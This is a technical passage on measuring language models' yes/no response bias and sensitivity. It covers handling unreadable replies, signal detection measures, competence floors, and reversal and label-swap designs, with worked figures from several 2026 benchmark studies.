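Excluding unreadable replies gives a fair estimate only if the remaining items resemble the full test. On a balanced test, the exclusions can leave unequal numbers of items whose correct answer is yes and items whose correct answer is no.

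Model E answers yes to all 500 yes items. On the no items, it answers yes 100 times and gives an unreadable reply 400 times. It has 600 readable answers, 500 of them correct, so its validity rate (60%), valid-only accuracy (83.3%) and headline accuracy (50%) are the same as Model C's. But Model E never answers no, and its valid-only accuracy is 83.3% because yes is the correct answer for 500 of the 600 items with readable answers.

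So after exclusion, the chance level may no longer be 50%. If v_yes and v_no are the validity rates on yes items and no items, a program that gives the more favourable answer every time would score

larger of v_yes and v_no / (v_yes + v_no)

on the readable items. For Model E, this is 100 / (100 + 20) = 83.3%, exactly what it scored. (Its unreadable replies do carry some information, since they occur only on no items, but valid-only accuracy doesn't measure that.)

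To check for this problem, the evaluator compares the two validity rates. A standard test statistic is

z = (v_yes − v_no) / √(v(1 − v)(1/n_yes + 1/n_no))

where v is the overall validity rate and n_yes and n_no are the numbers of items. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a model gives readable answers on 460 of 500 yes items and 430 of 500 no items. Then z is 3.0, which is clearly significant, but the chance level after exclusion rises only to 51.7%. The evaluator should look at the size of the difference as well as its significance.

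Differences in item difficulty can distort the score even when the two classes have equal validity rates. Suppose a test has 500 easy items, on which a model is 90% accurate, and 500 hard ones, on which it guesses. If every reply were readable, it would score 70%. Now suppose that 480 easy replies are readable but only 160 hard ones are, because the model reasons longer on hard items and runs out of tokens. It gets 432 + 80 = 512 of the 640 readable items right. Excluding the unreadable replies gives 80.0%, which is 10 points too high, and counting them as wrong gives 51.2%, which is 18.8 points too low.

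The remedy is to calculate valid-only accuracy at each difficulty level and weight the levels by their share of the full test, which here gives (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%. This works if the items with readable answers are typical of their level. Difficulty should be measured independently of the model's own answers, for example by the number of premises or the share of other models that got the item right.

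The share of valid replies varies between tests of different difficulty, but it doesn't always fall as tests get harder. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked Qwen3-14B to state its confidence along with each answer. The model gave a readable confidence score in 98.0% of replies on TriviaQA, where it was 73% accurate, and in 72.3% on NQ-open, where it was 44% accurate. On the hardest of the four question sets, where it was 7% accurate, the figure was 84.9%. Evaluators should measure the rate of unreadable replies on each test rather than assume it rises with difficulty.

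The problem is worse when a study compares conditions with different rates of valid responses. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested whether longer reasoning makes Llama models overconfident, using 47 trap questions designed to mislead them. A valid response needed both an answer and a confidence level that the parser could turn into a number, so "moderately confident" didn't count. Of 1,368 responses, 574 (42%) were valid. The total seems to include about 240 responses to other questions, while the 574 includes only responses to trap questions. If so, the validity rate on the trap questions was closer to 51%.

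Hiremath and Hiremath warn that an uncertain model may be more likely to hedge or refuse, in which case the valid responses alone would make it look more confident than it is. They also suspect that longer replies more often contain a readable confidence level. The short and long reasoning conditions would then cover different questions, which would account for part of any difference between their results. Comparing the conditions only on questions with valid responses in all of them, and reporting how many questions remain, would partly address this. For future studies, Hiremath and Hiremath suggest forcing the model to produce a readable answer, for instance by constrained decoding. This prevents missing answers but may also change the answers the model gives.

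## Comparing accuracy on yes items and no items

Once the parser works, the evaluator can group the readable answers by whether the correct answer was yes or no. Comparing accuracy between the two groups takes a few lines of code and shows whether a model that scores near 50% favours one answer.

### The two-by-two table

Here are the results of an invented model on 500 yes items and 500 no items:

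| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes items | 475 | 25 |
| No items | 275 | 225 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of yes items to which the model answers yes, here 475 / 500 = 0.95. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of no items to which it wrongly answers yes, here 275 / 500 = 0.55. Two summary figures follow from them:

yes-rate = (H + FA) / 2 = 75%
balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − FA) / 2 = 70%

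Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on yes items (H) and the accuracy on no items (1 − FA). It equals ordinary accuracy if there are as many readable answers to yes items as to no items. If the numbers differ, balanced accuracy is the safer figure, because a program that always gives the same answer still scores 50% on it.

A model with no information about the items says yes equally often to yes items and no items, so its hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA) differ only by chance. This model's H is 40 points higher than its FA, so it clearly has some information, even though it gets only 45% of the no items right.

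### Separating sensitivity from bias

The difference between H and FA is an imperfect measure of how well a model can tell yes items from no items, because it shrinks whenever the model gives nearly the same answer to every item. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, deals with this by modelling how the answers arise.

Suppose each item gives the model some amount of evidence for yes. The evidence is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is d′/2 on yes items and −d′/2 on no items. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, c.

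The distance between the two means, d′ ("d-prime"), is the model's sensitivity. The threshold, c, is its criterion. A c of 0 means no bias towards either answer, a negative c means the model answers yes too readily, and a positive c means it answers no too readily. People's criteria differ too. According to *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, fingerprint experts lean towards answering "different" and novices towards "same".

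If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)
FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Let z be the inverse of Φ (NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet), so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both equations gives

z(H) = d′/2 − c
z(FA) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

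For the invented model, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.55) is 0.13, so d′ is 1.52 and c is −0.89. Without the model's bias, its accuracy would be Φ(d′/2), or about 78% instead of 70%.

A stronger bias can hide the same ability almost completely. In this table, d′ is always 1.5 and only the criterion changes:

| c | Accuracy on yes items | Accuracy on no items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
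| −1 | 96.0% | 40.1% | 68.1% |
| −2 | 99.7% | 10.6% | 55.1% |
| −3 | 100.0% | 1.2% | 50.6% |

The evaluator should also calculate the standard error of d′:

SE = √[ H(1 − H) / (n_yes × φ(z(H))²) + FA(1 − FA) / (n_no × φ(z(FA))²) ]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and n_yes and n_no are the numbers of yes items and no items. For the invented model, the 95% interval for d′ runs from 1.3 to 1.7. The model in an earlier section that said yes to 463 of 500 yes items and 437 of 500 no items has a d′ of 0.30, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.52. This interval excludes zero, which agrees with Fisher's exact test.

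### Rates of 0 or 1

If a model says yes to every yes item, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half an answer to each cell of the table:

H = (yes answers on yes items + 0.5) / (n_yes + 1)
FA = (yes answers on no items + 0.5) / (n_no + 1)

Evaluators should apply it to every model so that the figures are comparable. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* does the same for every physician it studied, although only some had extreme rates.

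Another method changes only the extreme rates, replacing 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate the rate. Either way, the number of items limits how high d′ can go. In the memory experiments of *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant*, the maximum possible d′ was 3.18 in one condition and 1.93 in another that had fewer trials. Comparing d′ between a large group of items and a small one can therefore be misleading when performance is near perfect.

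For near-chance scores, d′ is hard to interpret when a model almost always gives the same answer. If the model says yes to all 1,000 items, the corrected H and FA are both 0.999, so d′ is 0 and c is −3.09, whether or not the model has any information about the items. If it says no to one of the no items, d′ rises to 0.34. With three such answers, d′ is 0.63, although three no answers placed at random would all fall on no items one time in eight.

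Yes-rates this extreme are common. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

A small test can show that a model is biased without showing whether it has any sensitivity. In *FriendBench* (2026), models judge whether two people know each other or are strangers. The best model working from text recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 20.8% of the people who knew each other, a balanced accuracy of 56%. These percentages are consistent with 44 and 10 correct answers out of 48 each. With the log-linear correction, those counts give a bias (c) of 1.06, which matches the published value, and a sensitivity (d′) of 0.54. The interval for c runs from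 about 0.7 to 1.4, so the model is clearly biased towards answering "strangers". The interval for d′ runs from −0.1 to 1.2, which includes zero, so the model may be unable to tell the two groups apart.

### When the evidence varies more on one kind of item

The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out on yes items and no items. If it isn't, d′ changes with the threshold even though the model's information stays the same. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on no items, and a mean and standard deviation of 1.5 on yes items:

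| Threshold | H | FA | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 1.5 |

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the assumption of equal spreads on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 168,000 answers to factual questions, and found that it failed in all 42 conditions. The study compared the models' correct answers with their incorrect ones, using the probability of each answer as the evidence. It therefore shows that unequal spreads occur in language models, but it does not measure how much the spreads differ between yes items and no items.

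The same experiments suggest that evaluators shouldn't use temperature to correct a bias. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion, but it also changed how well the probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers, and it made the answers worse. On one set of questions, the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

It is sensible to report the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA) alongside d′, and to be careful when comparing d′ between models with very different yes-rates. Where answer probabilities are available, AUROC avoids d′'s assumption about how scores are distributed.

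### Twenty-nine models on "probably" and "might"

Hasan and colleagues designed their July 2026 test to detect a fixed preference for yes or no. It has 14,320 prompts built from 15 templates. Eleven templates contain a valid inference, such as the step from "she will probably come" to "she might come". The other four contain an invalid one, such as concluding that Ann and Ben will probably both come because each probably will. If each is 60% likely to come and they decide independently, the chance that both come is only 36%.

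Every inference appears in a plain question ("Is it true that...?") and a negated one ("Is it false that...?"), which reverses the correct answer. The evaluator therefore gets four groups of items:

| | Plain question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | Yes | No |
| Invalid inference | No | Yes |

Because most of the templates are valid, a program that says yes to every plain question and no to every negated one would score 73% without reading the premises. Hasan and colleagues give the four groups equal weight so that this program gets 50% on yes items and 50% on no items.

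The study's main measure is the competence floor, which is the lower of a model's accuracy on yes items and its accuracy on no items. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that flips a coin has a floor of about 0.5. With reasoning switched off wherever possible, only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 0.5. Gemma 4 31B had the highest floor at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642.

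This table shows five of the models. The published accuracies don't include d′ and c, but they are easy to calculate from them:

| Model | Headline accuracy | Unreadable | Accuracy on yes items | Accuracy on no items | Floor | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 87.1% | 0.675 | 1.58 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 0.0% | 45.5% | 79.9% | 0.455 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
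| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 9.5% | 0.095 | 0.22 | −1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 14.3% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 0.469 | about 0.3 | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 20.2% | 61.5% | 38.6% | 0.1% | 0.001 | – | – |

Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B have similarly low sensitivity and differ mainly in their criterion. Because Qwen's d′ is 0.22, correcting its bias would bring its accuracy on this test to only about 54%.

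The values of d′ and c for Llama rest on the assumption that its unreadable replies are spread evenly over the four groups. Of its readable replies, 54% are correct. Its floor on those replies would be about 0.55, so Llama falls short of 0.5 because of its unreadable replies. This doesn't show that Llama reasons well, and with only 15 templates, a couple of them could account for a difference this small.

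DeepSeek-R1 7B's readable answers are nearly all yes, so they vary too little to estimate d′. Its share of unreadable replies depends on the names in the prompt, ranging from 46% with Indian names to 87% with Japanese names, while accuracy on the readable replies stays between 51% and 57%. The model gives fewer readable answers about people with Japanese names, which someone looking only at headline accuracy could mistake for worse reasoning.

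### What the competence floor measures

The floor is easy to calculate, and it exposes models that always give the same answer. But it combines sensitivity and bias in one number, as its formula shows:

floor = balanced accuracy − ½ × |accuracy on yes items − accuracy on no items|

Hasan and colleagues report that models with a larger bias had a lower floor, with a correlation of −0.82. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because they define bias as the difference between the two accuracies, and the formula for the floor subtracts half of the bias.

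The invented model at the start of this section has a floor of 0.45, below the 0.5 of a coin flipper, although its d′ is 1.52 and its balanced accuracy is 70%. GPT-5.4-mini is a real example, with a floor of 0.455 and a d′ of 0.72.

Even that understates what GPT-5.4-mini can do. On plain questions it says yes to 67.1% of the valid inferences and 11.3% of the invalid ones, for a d′ of 1.65. On negated questions its d′ is −0.16, so it does no better than guessing. The model recognises many of the valid inferences but fails when the question is negated, and neither its floor nor its overall d′ shows this difference.

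The floor can also rank models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 12B passes with 0.518 and DeepSeek-R1 32B fails with 0.218, but DeepSeek's d′ is at least 0.84, while Gemma's is only 0.13. DeepSeek fails because it answers yes too often. Its d′ is also higher than Gemma's on plain questions and on negated questions taken separately.

A high floor is much better evidence that a model can do the task than a low floor is that it can't. If both accuracies are at least f, then d′ is at least 2 × z(f), so Gemma 4 31B's floor of 0.675 guarantees a d′ of at least about 0.9. A low floor sets no upper limit on d′, so it doesn't prove that a model can't do the task. It still matters to anyone who has to use the answers as they come, because the model will be unreliable on at least one kind of item.

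Chance also affects the floor, because the floor is the lower of two noisy accuracies, one on yes items and one on no items. With 500 items of each kind, about three in four models that answered by coin flip would have a floor below 0.5.

Hasan and colleagues checked whether negation caused the low floors by recalculating them from plain questions alone. Ten models had floors above 0.5 instead of nine, because GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 E4B rose above that threshold and Gemma 3 12B fell below it. The most biased models stayed at the bottom, so their preference for one answer doesn't depend on negated questions.

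The bias isn't constant across items either. Qwen3 14B rejected the invalid inference about two probable events every time when it concerned two people at one event, but only 4% of the time when it concerned one person doing two things. A single value of c for the whole test averages over such differences, so it is worth calculating H and FA for each template too.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

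Accuracy also depended heavily on how a question expressed negation. Hasan and colleagues compared questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid" with otherwise identical ones containing "not correct" or "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the single words and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

All of these questions are negated, and "no" is the correct answer to 73% of them. Chance level is therefore not 50%, and a program that always answers "yes" would score 27%. A general shift towards "yes" could explain a large drop in accuracy, and Sonnet's rate of "yes" answers did rise from 23.5% to 84.5%.

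But the shift toward yes occurred only on valid inferences, whereas a response bias would have raised the rate on invalid ones too. The published figures imply that Sonnet wrongly said yes to about 12% of valid inferences when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and to about 96% when it used "not". On invalid inferences, it said yes about 54% of the time with either wording.

When the question contains "not", Sonnet's d′ is about −1.6. Laubrock explains that a bias can't make sensitivity negative, because it shifts the preference equally on all items. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, and suggest that this ambiguity confuses the models. "Confuses" seems too weak for Sonnet, which answers the valid items almost exactly as if the question meant "It's correct, isn't it?" Many people would read the question that way,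 so the negative d′ is arguably as much the fault of the answer key as of the model.

This explanation is incomplete, because "Is it not probable that...?" allows the same reading, yet accuracy on it was still 56.5%. Accuracy fell to 29.2% on "Does it not follow that...?", one of the five question forms in the main results. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered nearly every question in the form "Is it valid (or invalid) to conclude that...?", but only half of the questions that used "follow". This one awkward phrase is therefore part of the reason even the best model has a floor of just 0.675. An evaluator who needs negated questions should use "false" or "incorrect" and check each wording separately.

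### Changing a model's bias without changing its sensitivity

If sensitivity and criterion are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on decisions about when to act.

Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini have similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64) on When2Call, a benchmark in which a model decides whether a request needs a tool, such as a flight-status lookup, but they tend to make opposite errors. Calculated from the published accuracies and criteria, Gemma calls the tool for about 40% of the requests that need it and 10% of those that don't, while Phi calls it for about 86% and 58%, respectively. Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often, so advice based on accuracy alone would be wrong for one of them.

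Most of Gemma's and Phi's errors come from limited sensitivity, so correcting the bias would help less than one might expect from these lopsided errors. Under the equal-spread assumption, it would raise accuracy to roughly 70% for Gemma, whose d′ is about 1.0, and 67% for Phi, whose d′ is about 0.9.

Dong and colleagues then built their own test, FLIPACT, with 940 yes items and 940 no items. Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool is wise. A humidifier helps in a very dry room but is a bad idea in a dangerously wet one, so knowing what the tool does isn't enough to answer. A fixed rule gives each action a score from −3 to 3 for how much it helps. The researchers measure sensitivity as how steeply a model's yes-rate rises with this score, and the criterion as the score at which the yes-rate crosses 50%.

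In a test of 44 open models, Qwen3.5 35B and InternLM2.5 20B both scored 60%. The Qwen model got about 27% of the yes items and 93% of the no items right, while the InternLM model got about 87% and 33%. Sensitivity generally increased with size within a model family, but size didn't determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral Small 24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

To move the criterion, the researchers added a vector to a model's internal activations to make the model answer yes more often. They then trained the original model to reproduce the altered copy's answer probabilities. In Qwen3 8B, the criterion moved from +2.33 to −2.11, while sensitivity did not change significantly (0.47 to 0.55). Accuracy rose by one to five points across four models, and sensitivity did not change significantly in any of them. A random vector of the same size moved the criterion at most a fifth as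 far.

This is good evidence that a model's criterion can shift with little change in its sensitivity. However, equivalence tests ruled out a sensitivity change of more than 0.12 for only two of the four models and were inconclusive for the other two.

Training the same four models on the correct answers, by contrast, raised their sensitivity, moved their criteria close to zero and increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points. However, the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over reliably to other benchmarks.

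The experiments also show that d′ can mislead when the spreads are unequal. On QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, the retrained Qwen3 8B had a criterion about 2 units lower and a d′ 0.72 higher. But its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell by 0.012. The model was no better at telling the two kinds of problem apart. Its d′ rose only because the threshold had moved, and an evaluator would naturally mistake that rise for a large improvement in ability.

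A model's criterion can also differ between tests and between prompts. Across 18 models, the criterion on FLIPACT had almost no correlation with the criterion on When2Call or QuestBench. When Laubrock changed the share of AI-written texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%, the criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons. Evaluators therefore need to measure bias on the test they are interpreting, with the same prompt, rather than reuse a correction from another benchmark.

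## Reversing questions and swapping answer labels

A model that answers yes to 90% of the questions on a balanced test may favour the word "yes", the option printed first, or affirming whatever the question says. It may also judge most of the claims to be true, whichever word expresses that. To find out which, an evaluator asks about the same items several times and changes one feature of the prompt at a time.

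### Asking the reversed question

Suppose an evaluator has 500 claims, half of them true, and asks about each one twice: "Is this claim correct?" and "Is this claim incorrect?" A consistent model gives opposite answers to the two questions, even when it is wrong about the claim. These four invented models each get exactly 500 of the 1,000 answers right:

| Model | Both right | Both wrong | Yes to both | No to both |
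|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Always says yes | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Judges every claim correct | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlooks the "in" in "incorrect" | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

A model that always says yes and a model that judges every claim correct give the same answers to the original question. When the question is reversed to ask whether the claim is incorrect, the first model still says yes but the second says no. Subtracting a fixed preference for yes therefore suits the first model but not the second, for which a correction that helps with one question hurts with the other.

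The last model scores 100% on the original question and 0% on the reversed one, which its overall score of 50% hides.

Two numbers summarise a pair of questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, calls them stance and bias. With y₁ for the share of yes answers to the original question and y₂ for the share to the reversed one, they are

stance = y₁ − y₂
bias = y₁ + y₂ − 1

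Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. A model that always says yes has a stance of 0 and a bias of 1, while a model that judges every claim to be correct has a stance of 1 and a bias of 0.

If the model answers each question once, the bias is also the share of pairs with two yes answers minus the share with two no answers. For example, if 140 of 500 pairs have two yes answers and 60 have two no answers, the bias is 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.21 if each pair counts as one observation.

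Counting the answer patterns also shows how a change in the prompt causes errors. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) paired true and false claims about images, with 96 pairs of answers per model. When the questions came with swapped hints, Qwen3 went from answering both claims correctly to answering no to both on 29 pairs, which lowered its accuracy on those pairs from 100% to 50%. No pairs changed in the opposite direction.

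### Swapping the printed order and the labels

Most yes/no prompts end with "Answer yes or no", which prints yes first. A preference for yes may therefore be a preference for the first option. To check, the evaluator asks both questions again with "Answer no or yes" and calculates the bias for each order:

word effect = ½ × (bias with yes first + bias with no first)
position effect = ½ × (bias with yes first − bias with no first)

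A positive word effect is a bias towards "yes", and a positive position effect is a bias towards the first option. Their sum is the total bias when "yes" is listed first, which is what an ordinary reversal test measures.

The word effect still mixes two things, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate them, the evaluator replaces the words with neutral labels, for instance by telling the model to answer A for yes or B for no. Half of the prompts make A mean yes and half make B mean yes. Combined with two wordings and two printed orders, this gives eight versions of every item. Four effects follow from simple counts over all eight:

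| Effect | Share to count |
|---|---|
| Stance | Answers that judge the claim correct |
| Verdict | Answers that mean yes |
| Label | Answers that are the letter A |
| Position | Answers that choose the option printed first |

Each effect is 2 × share − 1. A model that always answers A has a label effect of 1. Its other three effects are 0 because A means yes in half of the versions, comes first in half, and marks the claim as correct in half. The other effects cancel only across all eight versions, so if one reply is unreadable, the evaluator should leave out the whole set of eight.

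### Ten models on moral dilemmas

Huang applied this design to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models between June and August 2026. Running the models with different reasoning settings gave 23 configurations, which produced about 1.35 million replies. The test had 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person for the greater good. Two of them often triggered refusals, so the main results cover the other 18.

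The reversal changed one word, turning "Do you approve" into "Do you oppose". Huang also had the models rate the options on numerical scales, and so could estimate each model's view without a yes/no answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias on the ordinary reversal test, at −0.91. It answered no to almost everything, whether the question asked if it approved or opposed. Most of the bias was a preference for the word "no" (a word effect of −0.70), and the rest was a preference for the option printed last (a position effect of −0.21). When "no" was printed first, the two effects opposed each other and the bias shrank to about −0.48. Averaged over both orders, 15% of the answers were yes.

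With the letters A and B, Sonnet's verdict effect was only +0.04, which isn't distinguishable from zero, so these results show no sign of a general tendency to reject. But Sonnet answered A only about 30% of the time, so the letters weren't neutral for this model either. Many of Sonnet's replies were unreadable, and its yes/no figures come from 43% of the planned sets of matched questions.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looks almost unbiased on the ordinary test, at −0.08. With letters as labels, however, 71% of its answers meant yes, a verdict effect of +0.42 and the largest of any configuration. The effect also appeared with other labels, such as 1 and 2. A likely explanation is that Luna is biased towards affirming but against the word "yes", and that these biases roughly cancel in an ordinary yes/no test.

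Luna's result depends on how the question is reversed, though. Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations, replacing the whole question with one about the opposite course of action instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose":

| Effect | Sonnet 4.5, one word swapped | Sonnet 4.5, question rewritten | Luna, one word swapped | Luna, question rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reversal test | −0.91 | −0.96 | −0.08 | −0.35 |
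| Word | −0.70 | −0.85 | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Position | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Verdict (A/B labels) | +0.04 | −0.07 | +0.42 | +0.13 |

Sonnet's diagnosis is nearly the same with both methods. Luna's verdict effect shrinks to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and Luna instead shows a clear preference for "no". It is therefore safer to claim only that Luna favours affirmative verdicts on approve/oppose questions. Evaluators who rely on a reversal test should use at least two kinds of reversal.

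Reasoning reduced some of these effects. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's bias on the ordinary test moved 0.70 closer to zero. As Luna's reasoning effort rose from none to low to high, its verdict effect fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22. Its results on the ordinary test barely changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), so that test alone would not have shown the improvement.

All 23 configurations had at least one effect that was significantly different from zero. This held for 20 after correcting for multiple comparisons and excluding very small effects. The number of replies makes these results look more certain than they are, because all the replies concern the same 18 dilemmas.

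### What carries over to questions with correct answers

The design works just as well for factual or logical questions, and the answers are easier to interpret. A claim with a definite truth value is either correct or incorrect, so a model that says no to both questions has made a mistake. On a moral question, two noes may be a coherent answer, because someone may neither approve of nor oppose something. This probably isn't the main reason for the double noes here, since models that could answer in their own words chose a side 97.5% of the time.

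Stance needs a different reading, because a dilemma has no answer key. On a test with correct answers, the evaluator calculates stance separately for true and false claims. Over both wordings,

accuracy = 50% + (stance on true claims − stance on false claims) / 4

with stance written as a percentage. Bias doesn't appear in the formula, but a strong bias pushes both stances towards zero and so pulls accuracy towards 50%.

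The sizes of the effects don't carry over. In Huang's data, bias was largest on dilemmas where a model had no clear view and nearly vanished where it did. Huang describes this with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

Here p is the share of answers that favour the act, θ is the model's view from the rating scales, m is the size of the pull, and s controls how gradually the answers change as the view changes. The sign is plus when yes favours the act and minus when no does. The bias is the difference between the two values of p. With m = 0.3 and s = 0.3, a dilemma with θ = 0 gives shares of 73% and 27%, a bias of 0.46. A dilemma with θ = 0.9 gives 98% and 88%, a bias of only 0.10, although the pull is the same.

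On a test with correct answers, the strength of the evidence corresponds to θ. Near-chance scores often come from items on which a model has little evidence, and on these items even a modest tendency toward one response can decide most of the answers. A small bias on easy items therefore doesn't mean that the bias will be small on hard ones.

### Do models prefer "no"?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question says, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests whether language models do the same. Five models answered questions about legal texts in five wordings, including a neutral choice ("Valid" or "Void"), "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the models favour "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, although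 Llama 3.3 70B was an exception on the "disagree" wording. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The published counts don't support this conclusion well. Braun compared the number of noes with how often a model chose the second option ("Void") in the neutral question. That is reasonable for "Do you agree?", where no means void, but no to "Do you disagree?" means valid. The bias formula avoids the problem by using only the yes answers to the two opposite questions. Here it is applied to the 3,394 English items:

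| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | −0.02 |

Four of the five models lean towards yes, and GPT-4o has almost no bias. Compared with the neutral question, both wordings moved answers away from the first option. The neutral question always printed that option first, so a position effect in the baseline may explain the shift.

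Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) give better evidence of a preference for "no" in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They asked eight models about moral stories in six languages, using opposite wordings such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" All 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no", and on average about 39% of the answers were "yes". When the models chose between lettered statements, they also leaned towards the statement that repeated the question's key word. Reversing the order of the statements doesn't remove this bias, so the evaluator has to reverse the question too.

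A preference for no may depend on what a model knows. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, first sorted questions by whether each of four models had correct knowledge, incorrect knowledge or none. They then asked each question in a yes/no form and as a choice between two full statements, and calculated

negative bias = ½ × (D for yes/no − D for statements)

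where D is accuracy on no items minus accuracy on yes items. A positive value means that the model leans further towards the negative answer when it has to say "no" than when it can choose a statement with the same meaning.

The bias was strongest on questions for which a model lacked the relevant knowledge, where it was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Giving the models a text with the relevant facts reduced the bias, and allowing "unanswerable" as a reply also reduced it in most cases. When the correct answer was yes and GPT-4o lacked the relevant knowledge, it changed 62% of its noes to "unanswerable" but only 34% of its yeses, so many of the noes were apparently substitutes for "I don't know".

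However, when given the extra option, Qwen2.5 7B changed 60% of its correct "no" answers to "unanswerable" on questions where it had the right knowledge.

These results give reason not to assume that a model's bias is masking an ability, since the model may answer no because it lacks the relevant knowledge. A weaker bias on familiar questions doesn't show which explanation is right, because the formula in the previous subsection also predicts this for a constant pull.

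Song and colleagues also found that written reasoning usually increased the bias, but in Huang's study it greatly reduced Sonnet 4.5's bias. The studies' models, questions and methods differ too much to tell why the results differ. Evaluators should measure bias with the reasoning setting they plan to use.

### Questions without a real answer

An evaluator can test for shortcuts with questions that are impossible to answer. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. They gave each question four random options and marked one as correct at random. Because the questions have no real answers, a model that reliably scores above the 25% chance level is using a shortcut.

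None of the 13 models the researchers tested averaged below 40% in the standard format, and some had a median above 95%. Each prompt included five worked examples, and in most versions of the test the researchers moved the correct option to a chosen position in both the examples and the question. A model could therefore score well by copying the position of the correct answers in the examples. The reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the examples.

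Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option. Median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points, and several models dropped to nearly 25%. Other models stayed around 50%, so the new format removed only part of the problem.

A yes/no version could use questions about invented towns, such as "Is Tolva larger than Brenik?", with random labels and the same instructions and worked examples as the real test. A score well above 50% would mean that something in the prompt reveals the labels. The yes-rate would show which answer the model favors when it has no evidence. Random words work poorly in a test of logic, because a meaningless conclusion doesn't follow from meaningless premises, so "no" would be the right answer.

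### Choosing a reversal that isn't harder

All of these comparisons assume the reversed question is as easy to understand as the original, which is often not true. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that six base models got at least 88.7% of affirmative prompts right but did much worse on negated ones.

Reversing the meaning of the answers can also lower scores. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was correct. They measured AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.67 when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect and 0.62 when "no" meant correct. It fell by an average of 0.13 over four such reversals, although the models' internal activations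 still contained most of the information about whether the answer was correct.

Swapping the letters A and B is probably safer than making "no" mean correct. In the same experiments, a classifier trained on the models' activations worked almost equally well whichever letter meant correct, but much worse when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped.

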